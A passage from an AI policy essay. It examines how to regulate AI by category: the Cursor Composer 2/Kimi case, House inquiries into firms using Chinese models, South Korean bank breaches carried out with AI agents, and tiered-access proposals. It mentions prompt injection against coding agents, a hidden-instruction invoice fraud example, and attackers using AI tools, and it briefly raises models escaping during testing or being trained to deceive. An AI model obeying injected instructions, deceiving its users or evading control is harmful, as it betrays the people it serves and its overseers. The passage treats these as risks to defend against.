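4. Choose a control that this party can apply. If the party is a supplier, the firm can write the control into the contract or give the supplier less to lose or misuse.
5. Repeat the steps when the model, host, permissions or use changes.

A brand name is too vague for step 1. The coding tool Cursor, for example, lets programmers choose between models, so two colleagues with the same subscription may send code to different hosts. If the firm cannot get an answer, it should assume the worst plausible one until the supplier shows otherwise.

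### Cursor's coding model

Cursor's developer, the San Francisco company Anysphere, released its own model for the tool, Composer 2, on 19 March 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) described the release in a letter to the company. Anysphere had advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and mentioned a base model without naming it. Within hours, an outside developer found an identifier in Cursor's API traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released in January. Anysphere then confirmed the origin, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

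Suppose the German manufacturer wants its programmers to use Composer 2 on the software that handles customers' orders. The agent may edit a copy of the code and run tests on it. A programmer reviews every change before it reaches the live system.

#### Capability

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active at a time, and that its intelligence and coherence clearly have room for improvement. For the manufacturer, the main harm is faulty code, which its own reviewers can catch. Anysphere bears any duties that come with a very capable model, and these could be substantial in the EU.

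Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Anysphere's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. That is nine times the one-third share at which the European Commission's guidelines suggest treating a company that alters a model as a provider. K2.5 appears to share the design of Kimi K2, so the earlier estimate for K2 allows a rough total:

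(3.0 × 10²⁴) ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is slightly above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about an eighth of California's threshold. It could easily be wrong, because K2.5 may have taken more training than K2, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives Robinson's quarter as a share of pre-training only. But it suggests a company can start with a model below the EU threshold and produce one above it. The manufacturer has no such duties itself and can ask Anysphere how it has met them.

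#### Permissions

An agent in Cursor can edit files, search and run commands. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) describes these abilities in Composer 2.5, the version that followed in May. The agent could delete the wrong files or be compromised by prompt injection. The manufacturer can prevent most of this by keeping the agent in the copy and giving it no passwords for the live system.

An agent may also add a malicious or outdated open-source component to the firm's software. In April, Anysphere announced a partnership with the security company Chainguard to steer generated code towards vetted components. The manufacturer should still check new components itself, because a reviewer looking for errors in the code may not ask where a library came from.

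#### Host

Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other firms, under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Moonshot did not say where the servers were. The arrangement may have changed since March, particularly as SpaceX bought Cursor in August.

The location matters because a coding tool can read so much. According to the two committees, Cursor may take in the code a programmer is writing, the files around it, the conversation and an index of the wider codebase. This could include trade secrets and the logic that controls who can log in. Anysphere and its host can prevent a leak from their own computers, so the contract should name every host and region, as with the note-taking tool, and forbid the suppliers from keeping the code or training on it. The customer can also keep its most sensitive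 files out of the agent's reach, which protects them even if a supplier breaks the contract.

#### Recall

Moonshot published the weights of K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, and cannot take them back, which protects Anysphere from a sudden withdrawal. Anysphere sells Composer 2 as a closed model and can replace or withdraw it at any time, so the manufacturer should be able to carry on without it.

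The manufacturer also cannot examine Composer 2's weights for behaviour inherited from the base model. Anysphere can test for such behaviour, but no test would rule it out. The committees asked Anysphere to describe any search it had done for hidden faults in its Chinese models, or explain why it had done none, and a customer could reasonably ask the same.

#### Use

The EU's AI Act does not list programming as a high-risk use. If managers began to rate programmers by their Cursor logs, Cursor could become high-risk in the same way as the meeting summariser. Only the manufacturer can prevent that, by forbidding its managers to use the logs this way and checking that they comply.

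### What three companies told Congress

The committees wrote to Airbnb as well as Anysphere in April 2026. They asked both companies about their decisions to use Chinese models and their communications with the models' developers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warned at the time that Chinese AI companies could give Beijing the data they collected from the two firms.

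Airbnb's reply removed much of the basis for that warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to IANS, Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

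DoorDash, which the committees added to the inquiry in July, reported that its staff had downloaded or tried out models from at least six Chinese companies. It reported putting 25 families of Chinese models to real use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run each one.

As with DeepSeek's models, hosting in the United States takes the Chinese developer out of the normal path of customers' messages but leaves several other concerns:

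- The American host still receives the data. The committees asked Anysphere for every contract term that would let a host or other supplier keep users' code or train on it, a question that applies equally to an American model.
- The model can still make mistakes or behave in ways its trainer built in. If Airbnb's summaries were wrong only once in a thousand times, that would be about 250 wrong summaries a day.
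- The complaint about copying is unaffected. The committees cited disclosures by American laboratories that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from American models. That harm falls on the American developers, and no customer of Airbnb or Cursor is safer or less safe because of it.
- Other people can still misuse the published weights, whatever Airbnb does with its copy.

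The chairmen's position had become more nuanced by July. In their letter to DoorDash, they accepted that companies choose these models for practical reasons such as lower cost, and called for tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk uses. However, the two committees published different versions of one sentence about companies' reliance on Chinese models. Federal policy should "scrutinize" that reliance in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), but "reduce" it in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

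A policy of reduction would count both Airbnb's summaries and, say, an agent that can operate a power station as failures. A policy of scrutiny could leave the summaries alone and concentrate on the agent. This tailored approach fits the companies' evidence better, because they mostly described customer service on American servers.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The House chairmen also described a series of bank breaches in South Korea, which came to light on 30 September 2026, as an early warning about Chinese models. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) gives an earlier count of more than 67,000.

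About 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits were exposed, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. By comparison, a 2025 breach at the retailer Coupang affected 33 million people.

Customers may still have reacted strongly. Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3 percent in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Some of that drop may be ordinary movement after the end of a quarter.

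Korean reporting supports the chairmen's statement that the attacker used a DeepSeek model with an open-source security-testing tool from China. But The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that American products were involved too. It cites the US security company CrowdStrike, which found that the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek and supplemented it with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

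CrowdStrike's finding also weakens Nathan Lambert's October argument that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although the model played only a supporting role.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the person speaks Chinese and wanted money. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, cautioned against blaming China just because of the tool's language, since anyone can download such software. South Korean police opened a full-scale investigation, according to CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026).

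#### Which rules could have helped

The rules on foreign-hosted apps and workplace tools would have made no difference, because the attack did not depend on any bank employee using DeepSeek. Rules on agents would have made little difference, because they require deployers to limit what an agent may do. Here the deployer was the attacker, who was already breaking hacking laws and was unlikely to follow those limits.

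Frontier rules might have helped a little. If they required xAI and Anthropic to watch for misuse of their services, those companies might have noticed the sessions and closed the accounts. The attacker would still have had DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model was a "flash" version, a name developers usually give to smaller and cheaper models, so a compute threshold could well have excluded it.

Only the developer or Beijing could have decided to withhold the weights, and only before the release, since South Korea has no power over either. The Korean reporting also does not make clear who hosted the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have cut off access if the attacker used its own service, but nobody could have done so if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

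The banks were best placed to prevent the harm. Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University told Lee that the attacker had entered through supporting networks, which are less secure than the banks' core systems. CrowdStrike found that the compromised systems included a loan enquiry service for brokers and a mobile work system for employees. Banks can protect such systems as carefully as their core ones and store fewer customer details on them. These ordinary security measures would work against any attacker, with or without AI.

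AI makes them more urgent. Lim estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks, if not months, for a campaign that took days. A bank that tests its supporting systems once a year is therefore more exposed than before. Park reports that Korean banks are now using AI to look for their own weaknesses.

### How the answers compare

Suppose instead that the manufacturer runs a small open-weight model on its own servers to translate internal messages from colleagues abroad. Employees paste in text and get translated text back.

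| | Composer 2 at the manufacturer | Attack on the Korean banks | Internal translation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model? | Strong at coding; possibly above the EU's compute threshold | Capable enough to speed up an attack | Modest |
| What may it do without asking? | Edit a copy of the code and run tests | Whatever the attacker allowed | Nothing beyond returning text |
| Who hosts it? | Fireworks AI, as of March; location to be confirmed | Unclear for the DeepSeek model | The manufacturer |
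| Can the release be recalled? | Composer 2 can; its Kimi base cannot | Not GLM-5.3, whose weights are public | No, but the firm can switch off its own copy |
| What does it serve? | Programming | Theft of customer data | Understanding internal messages |
| Who can prevent most of the harm? | The manufacturer for the agent's actions; Anysphere and the host for leaks from their systems | The banks | The manufacturer and its employees |
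| Main controls | Restricted access, code review, a contract on hosting and retention | Stronger supporting systems, less stored data, faster detection | A rule to check anything important with the sender |

The translation tool and the coding agent Composer 2 are both built on open weights, but the translation tool needs almost none of the controls that Composer 2 does. A firm that applied one policy to every product built on open weights would either require unnecessary paperwork for the translation tool or place too few controls on Composer 2.

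#### Changing one answer

If the manufacturer lets Composer 2 install its changes on the live ordering system without a programmer's review, only the answer about permissions changes. An error that a reviewer would have caught could then stop the firm from taking orders or corrupt existing orders.

The manufacturer can still prevent this with different controls. It could give the agent a separate account that can install new code but cannot delete the database or read customer records. Each change would have to pass automatic tests, and the system would return to the previous version if orders stopped arriving. The firm's servers, rather than the agent's own software, should enforce these limits.

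The other controls stay the same. The contract with Anysphere still has to name the host, the Kimi base needs the same tests, and programming is still not a high-risk use. But if the new account could read customer records, those records might reach the host along with the code, and the firm would have to reconsider the hosting terms and its duties under data protection law.

Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, though Constantin notes that the company has made no decision and set no timetable. Switching to an American base model would remove the worry about what Moonshot had trained into the model, and the risk that US sanctions on Moonshot would disrupt the product. But Cursor would still have access to just as much of the manufacturer's code, and an agent with access to the live system could do just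 as much damage.

### When the supplier does not name the model

Step 1 is hard to complete if a supplier hides the model's origin or doesn't know it. The chairmen warn in their report that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. Outsiders identified Composer 2's base model quickly because Anysphere had left an identifier in its traffic. A supplier that removed such an identifier would leave its customers with much less evidence of the model's origin.

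Testing a product is a poor way to identify the model it was built on. Further training changes how a model behaves, and The Decoder reports that Composer 2's benchmark results differ from K2.5's for that reason. Unrelated models can also give similar answers if their developers trained them on similar data, so similar answers don't prove a common origin.

Purchase records are reliable but incomplete. Airbnb's and DoorDash's accounts would show no payment to a Chinese developer. DoorDash's count of 25 model families also leaves out any that cost less than $5,000 to run, and cost is a bad guide to risk. For example, summarising a few hundred injury complaints would cost little, but the complaints could contain medical details.

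Disclosure rules, such as the House chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", would fill part of this gap. In April, the committees had asked Anysphere about going further and telling users the identity and country of origin of every model as it processed their data. The model's identity is more useful to a buyer than its country. If researchers found a flaw in Kimi K2.5, a manufacturer that knew its coding tool used that model could ask Anysphere whether Composer 2 had the same flaw. If the manufacturer knew only that the base model was Chinese, it could not tell whether the finding applied to its tool.

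A useful entry would give the base model and its version, every company that had altered it, the current host and region, and the date of the last change. The list would still depend on what each supplier knew and whether it was honest. A company that received a renamed model could pass on the wrong name in good faith, so the rules would need to penalize whoever first concealed the origin, which might be a company abroad.

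Lawmakers would also have to decide when a derivative model has changed so much that its origin no longer needs disclosing. A compute cut-off would be easy to apply but would produce odd results. The Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute, while handyai reports that 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute was Cursor's own, leaving 15 percent for the base. If the law exempted models whose base contributed less than 20 percent, Anysphere would have had to disclose Kimi in March but not in May, although both versions started from the same weights. Hidden behaviour in those weights might survive the extra training, so a disclosure rule should cover the base model however small its share of the compute.

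## Whether the categories need separate rules

The argument for separate rules has three premises:

1. The five categories produce different harms, through different causes.
2. Different parties can prevent those harms.
3. A rule works only if it binds a party that can prevent the harm.

If all three hold, lawmakers should write separate rules for each category. One law could contain all the rules, provided that a duty about hosting applied only to hosts, a duty about permissions only to those who set permissions, and so on. The five categories would not need separate regulators either.

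Lawmakers rarely start by identifying the harm they want to address. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in US states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The bills covered deepfakes, biased decisions, rogue AI systems and other subjects, but the media called them all "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein take no side on particular policies, but they want lawmakers to specify the harm before deciding where and how to intervene.

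### Do the harms have different causes?

The same ability can contribute to harms in several categories. A model good at finding software flaws is worth stealing while still in the laboratory. When it runs as an agent, it may find a way around its own restrictions, and if the developer publishes its weights, criminals get the same skill. Rescorla explains that general-purpose models have many abilities nobody specifically trained into them, and that they may need only tools and instructions to take on a new task. Controlling dangerous abilities at their source might therefore seem simpler than writing separate rules for agents and open weights.

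This objection is strong for cyberattacks and weapons. It fails for foreign hosting and hiring, because an app can send prompts abroad and a hiring tool can rank applicants unfairly whether the underlying model is weak or strong. Some harms, such as an agent accidentally overspending, become less likely as models improve.

When risks in different categories share a cause, that is a better reason to share tests than to merge rules. One evaluation of a model's hacking skills could help its developer decide whether to publish the weights, a host decide which customers to check, and a company decide how tightly to restrict an agent. The developer, host and company would still need different duties because they take different precautions.

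Not every harm needs its own rule. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of algorithmic pricing, in which companies use AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. This harms customers' privacy and finances, and limiting the data companies collect might reduce both harms.

### Can anyone prevent them?

The many-hands problem described earlier for agents complicates the claim that different parties can prevent the harms. Rescorla counts five kinds of participant in a typical system: the model provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, the data they feed in, and the outside systems it contacts. If any of them misbehaves, the whole system can misbehave.

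In the earlier example of the fraudulent invoice, suppose the payment goes through only if three safeguards fail: the model obeys the hidden instruction, the product's filter misses it, and the customer's payment check misses it too. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one fraudulent payment per 1,000 attempts. No party can rule out the fraud alone, but any of them can halve the risk by halving its own failure rate. If a law bound only the model's developer, and the company that built the product saved money by dropping its filter, the risk would rise to one in 100. The developer would then have to make its model ten times as reliable just to restore the original level of safety.

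The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form, which is that different parties can do most to *reduce* different harms. That still supports separate rules, and it is also a reason to impose duties on several parties for the same harm. Legal economists would put the heaviest duty on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost.

Sometimes that party had nothing to do with the AI. The researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a model, like the developer of a web browser, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Rescorla thinks policy on open models has to concentrate on the downstream effects of misuse. In the South Korean bank breaches, that would have meant rules on how banks protect their supporting networks, which a legislature might not think of as AI rules.

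### Must a rule bind exactly the right party?

Regulators often lack the information to target rules precisely, so frontier laws use training compute as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends this compromise because a government that waited for test results might act only after someone had stolen or misused the model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that a compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers.

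A blunt rule can be worth having even if most of the models it covers turn out to be harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that a compute threshold costs 20 developers $5 million a year each, or $100 million in total. If the rule removes a 1 percent annual chance of a $20 billion disaster, it prevents $200 million of expected harm a year. On these figures, adopting it now is better than waiting two years for a more precise test.

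Suppose the government extends the same duties to 10,000 companies that only use the models, at a cost of $50,000 each per year. That adds $500 million a year and prevents nothing further, because those companies cannot secure the weights or change the training. A rule can be justified even if it is imprecise about which developers it covers, but it is much harder to justify imposing duties on companies that cannot carry them out.

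A rule may also be useful because it produces information, even if the party it binds cannot prevent the harm. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. For example, one company's incident report may help another company avoid a similar incident.

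### Objections to separate rules

#### Gaps

Any boundary between rules can leave something uncovered. Sexton, for example, found agentic products that the rules for frontier models did not cover. Adding a rule for agents could address this, but it would also create new boundaries where the same thing could happen.

Merging the rules would not remove the problem, because a single law can also have gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the scope of that duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the definition may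 be part of the reason.

General law is the best protection against gaps, because a victim of negligence or fraud does not have to prove which AI category the product belonged to. It offers this protection only if the special rules leave it in force.

#### Label shopping

If duties depend on a label, companies have a reason to choose the label with the lightest duties. A developer could keep a model's reported compute just below a threshold by choosing a favourable way to count it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several unsettled questions about what to count, such as whether to include compute used to generate artificial training data or compute lost when a training run fails and restarts. A developer could also avoid a financial threshold by spreading its spending over several companies so that none of them reaches it.

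Courts and regulators have long experience with the second trick. Banking law, for example, has tests for whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious at the frontier because so few companies work there. That reply is much weaker for workplace software, where thousands of suppliers can call a ranking tool an "assistant", so the law has to classify these tools by what they do, whatever they are called.

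A trigger based on dangerous capabilities creates a worse incentive, because a developer can avoid the label by not looking for them. A law can counter this by requiring every large developer to test for such capabilities, whatever it expects to find.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, accuses the whole industry of label shopping in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout notes that AI companies have asked for their own regulator, immunity from laws against collusion, and preemption of state laws, all of which would separate AI from the law that binds everyone else. This is a serious objection to rules that *replace* general law, but lawmakers can answer it with a savings clause, which states that a new law leaves existing rights and duties intact.

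#### Compliance costs

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, warns that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants one federal law that overrides state rules. Londono's concern is with different governments regulating the same thing. For example, three state frontier laws may make a developer describe the same safety practices three times. A hosting rule and a hiring rule, by contrast, require different information, and most companies would face only one of them, if either.

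A company such as Anysphere, whose product raises several of the five questions, faces several sets of duties. Regulators could reduce that burden by accepting the same technical documents for all of them.

#### Labels that age

The "frontier" category becomes outdated fastest. Sexton cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that at least 30 models had passed the EU's compute threshold by June 2025 and projected that 357 would by 2030. Most of those 357 could not usefully be called frontier models.

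Thresholds also miss some models they should cover. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it almost certainly fell below the threshold California was then considering. Part of its ability came from using more compute on each answer, which isn't counted as training compute. Caputo (2025) concludes more broadly that if the era of ever larger pretraining runs is ending, regulations that assume progress comes from those runs face problems.

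*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the number. Existing laws differ in how easily they allow this. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The other categories depend less on numbers. For example, it will probably still be useful to ask who receives a user's prompts when training runs of 10²⁶ operations are ordinary.

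#### Harms that appear only in combination

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a powerful agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology. The other is much weaker but has learned non-public information about making biological weapons. An evaluator might pass each model separately, even though the agent could use the other model's knowledge to do what neither could do alone.

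If one company controls both models, a rule can require it to assess its systems together, which is one of the main arguments for regulating the developer as a whole. If a user combines models from two companies, neither developer may know. Only the user could then assess the combination, and someone planning an attack will not do so. Separate rules do not handle this case well, though regulators would lack the same information under a single rule for all AI.

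### Regulating uses and leaving models alone

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a prominent supporter of use-based regulation. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Legislators likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and regulated the websites and browsers built on them. Perault argues that fraud and civil rights laws contain no exception for AI, so governments should train and fund prosecutors to enforce them. Perault also argues that rules on development would mainly hurt startups, which cannot afford large legal teams. The firm invests in such startups, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion.

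Lorica (2026) takes a similar view in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and would by default apply existing law sector by sector. He also doubts that lawmakers can define what they want to stop. Would a pause on recursive self-improvement cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results?

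Britain already works largely this way. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes Baroness Lloyd's description of AI as "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". The best argument for this approach is the regulators' expertise. A medical regulator can recognise a dangerous diagnosis and does not need to predict what the next model will be able to do. Ritchie agrees that this works for some issues but also wants rules on the most powerful models.

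The hammer comparison fails for risks that arise before release. Unlike a hammer, an AI model could escape during testing, or be stolen and copied a million times. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training may give a model a tendency to deceive, which its users could neither detect nor correct. A rule on how people use AI would make little sense if the model defrauded its own user.

New use-based laws can also apply broadly. Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business could have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Relying on existing law avoids that paperwork, but Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*,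 compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline. They argue that each time a government stretches a law meant for another industry, the next problem becomes harder to fix.

Some sceptics of regulation now accept part of this criticism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that frontier models pose real risks, which existing government institutions are "poorly equipped to evaluate". a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still gives priority to punishing harmful uses, but it suggests that a federal office could test models for national-security capabilities, including the ability to evade human control. It also accepts a national transparency standard limited to basic facts such as a model's developer, release date and intended uses, which developers could meet without disclosing any safety tests.

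### Regulating frontier developers and leaving uses to existing law

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. They argue that some of the worst risks arise during training, when only the developer is present, and that regulators should use their limited technical expertise where it matters most. In their view, leaving customers alone also lets them experiment, which is how the economy gets most of the benefit from a new technology. They do not rule out new laws on uses, but note that many harmful uses are already illegal.

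Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues for binding duties on these companies. It says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be *adequate*, and that in two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them. Developers would face restrictions even without such a law, because ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified. A developer might well prefer published rules to unspecified ones.

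The weakness of this position is that it depends on dangerous abilities staying with a few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if such abilities spread widely, rules for large developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, beyond investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. GLM-5.3 has made that problem much less hypothetical since they wrote. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers cannot manage the risk alone.

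| Harm | Rules on uses only | Rules on frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes during testing | Too late, since nobody is using it yet | Can require containment and reporting |
| An agent overspends its owner's money | Can require spending limits | Miss the limits, which the deployer sets |
| An app sends prompts abroad | Data protection law can apply | Miss hosts that do not develop frontier models |
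| Criminals run downloaded weights | Punish criminals whom the police can find | Can require tests before release, but only from developers within reach |
| A hiring tool rejects suitable applicants | Can require notice and review | Leave the applicant to existing law |

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Both leave most workplace harms to existing law, and a16z now accepts some federal testing. They disagree mainly about how likely severe harm is before anyone uses a model, and whether the government should be able to demand more than information. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) combines the two. It proposes mandatory government testing of models that define the frontier before their release, and separate measures against misuse across the wider industry, including checks on customers' identities. This approach is more sensible because the failures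 in the table mostly fall in different rows.

### Two rules aimed at the wrong party

#### A ban on foreign weights to stop data transfers

Suppose a government wants to keep its citizens' data out of China, so it bans companies from running downloaded Chinese models. Of 100 companies that use Chinese models, 60 send prompts to services hosted in China. The other 40 run downloaded models on their own servers and send no data to China.

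The ban stops only the 40 companies that were not sending data to China. The other 60 use Chinese services that are still legal, and if ten of the 40 switch to those services, the number of companies sending data to China rises from 60 to 70.

The ban would make sense as a data rule only if downloaded models themselves sent data to China. Weights cannot open a network connection on their own, but an agent with web access might leak files if someone had trained it to. The government would need evidence that this danger was real and that companies could not prevent it more easily by blocking outgoing connections. It would also have to restrict the hosted services. If the government's real concern was hidden flaws, as it partly was in the DHS order against DeepSeek, the government should show that Chinese weights are more likely to have them.

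#### Frontier audits for scheduling software

The Great American AI Act, the House draft from June, would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If a legislature extended such audits to every company whose product contains a frontier model, they would also cover a 15-person firm that uses such a model through an API to plan shifts for shops.

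The auditors ask how the firm protects the model's weights, which the firm has never had. They also ask for its tests on biological weapons, though the model's developer has already run those tests. If each audit costs $200,000, two audits a year cost the firm $400,000, a fifth of its $2 million revenue. For a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year, the same bill is 0.04 percent of spending.

The firm passes without anyone checking whether its software gives worse shifts to people who have taken sick leave. An employer could test that in an afternoon by giving the software two staff records that differ only in sick days.

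The audit would make sense if the firm held powerful weights or had altered them in a dangerous way, or if building a dangerous model had become cheap enough for a 15-person company. Even then, the auditors would be examining the firm's model, and someone would still have to check the shifts.

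## Tiered rules: an academic proposal and the systems of the EU and China

A tier is a class of systems, developers or uses subject to the same duties. Tiers let a law impose heavy duties on a company that trains frontier models and light ones on a 15-person firm that plans shop shifts. They work only if the criteria for assigning them are connected to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

### What a tier system must specify

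Anyone who designs a tier system has to settle five things:

1. What it classifies, which may be a model, a finished product, a use or a company.
2. What it measures, such as training compute, revenue or the effect on somebody's job.
3. Where the cut-off lies.
4. Which duties apply on each side of the cut-off.
5. Who assigns the tier, and who can correct a mistake.

California's SB 53, for example, classifies developers by training compute and revenue, and each developer works out for itself whether the law covers it. Colorado's argument over when software "materially influences" a decision is about where the cut-off lies.

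Tier systems also differ in whether they give a product one rank or several. Film ratings combine violence and bad language into one age limit. Lorries are classified separately by weight, height and hazardous cargo, each with its own restrictions, so the driver of a tall lorry has to avoid low bridges but doesn't need training in chemical spills. A single rank is easier to explain and enforce. Separate classifications make companies check more lists, but they keep the reason for each restriction clear.

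### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Toh and Jain, who work with the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, propose a single set of tiers that regulators would use to decide which users may obtain which AI systems. Most earlier proposals on open models instead guide a developer's choice of how to release one. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, for instance, would tie the openness of a release to evidence that the developer can reduce its risks.

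| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2: AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not publicly downloadable |

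There is also a ceiling above Tier 3, a level of capability and autonomy that nobody should build or deploy on any terms.

Regulators would assign tiers along four axes, including capability, domain, and usage and safety. They would measure capability by training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities, and the tests should carry the most weight at the border of Tier 3. High compute can raise a system's tier, but low compute isn't proof that a lower tier is right. The domain axis raises the tier of systems for fields such as biological design, critical infrastructure, defence, aviation and financial markets. The usage and safety axis combines the developer's declared purpose with evidence of how safely the system behaves.

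The autonomy axis has five levels:

- Level 0: the system only responds to prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms their use.
- Level 2: it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- Level 3: it works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment.

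Each axis gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

**T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage and safety)**

This rule makes it harder for developers to change a model's tier by relabeling it. For example, calling a powerful model educational wouldn't move it into Tier 1, because its capability would still put it in Tier 3.

#### A maths tutor and an invoice agent

Suppose two products use the same small open-weight model. One is a school's maths tutor, which marks pupils' answers, explains their mistakes and suggests the next exercise. The other is a manufacturer's invoice agent, which reads bills and pays suppliers without a clerk's approval.

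| Axis | Maths tutor | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Modest: Tier 1 | The same model: Tier 1 |
| Autonomy | Level 0: Tier 1 | Level 3: towards Tier 3 |
| Domain | Schoolwork: Tier 1 | Paying bills, which is not a listed domain: Tier 1 |
| Usage and safety | Education: Tier 1 | Autonomous operation: Tier 3 |
| Result | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |

Toh and Jain do not specify exactly how autonomy levels convert to tiers, writing only that levels 3 and 4 push a system "toward Tier 3". The usage axis settles the question by placing any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3. The agent's autonomy therefore counts twice, and is the only thing separating the agent from the tutor.

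The tutor may not stay in Tier 1, where the table puts it. A system whose safeguards people can remove, as they can with most open-weight models, may have to move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. But a small maths model has little dangerous knowledge for safeguards to hold back, so a regulator would have to decide whether Tier 1 requires durable safeguards.

#### Whether the highest axis should decide

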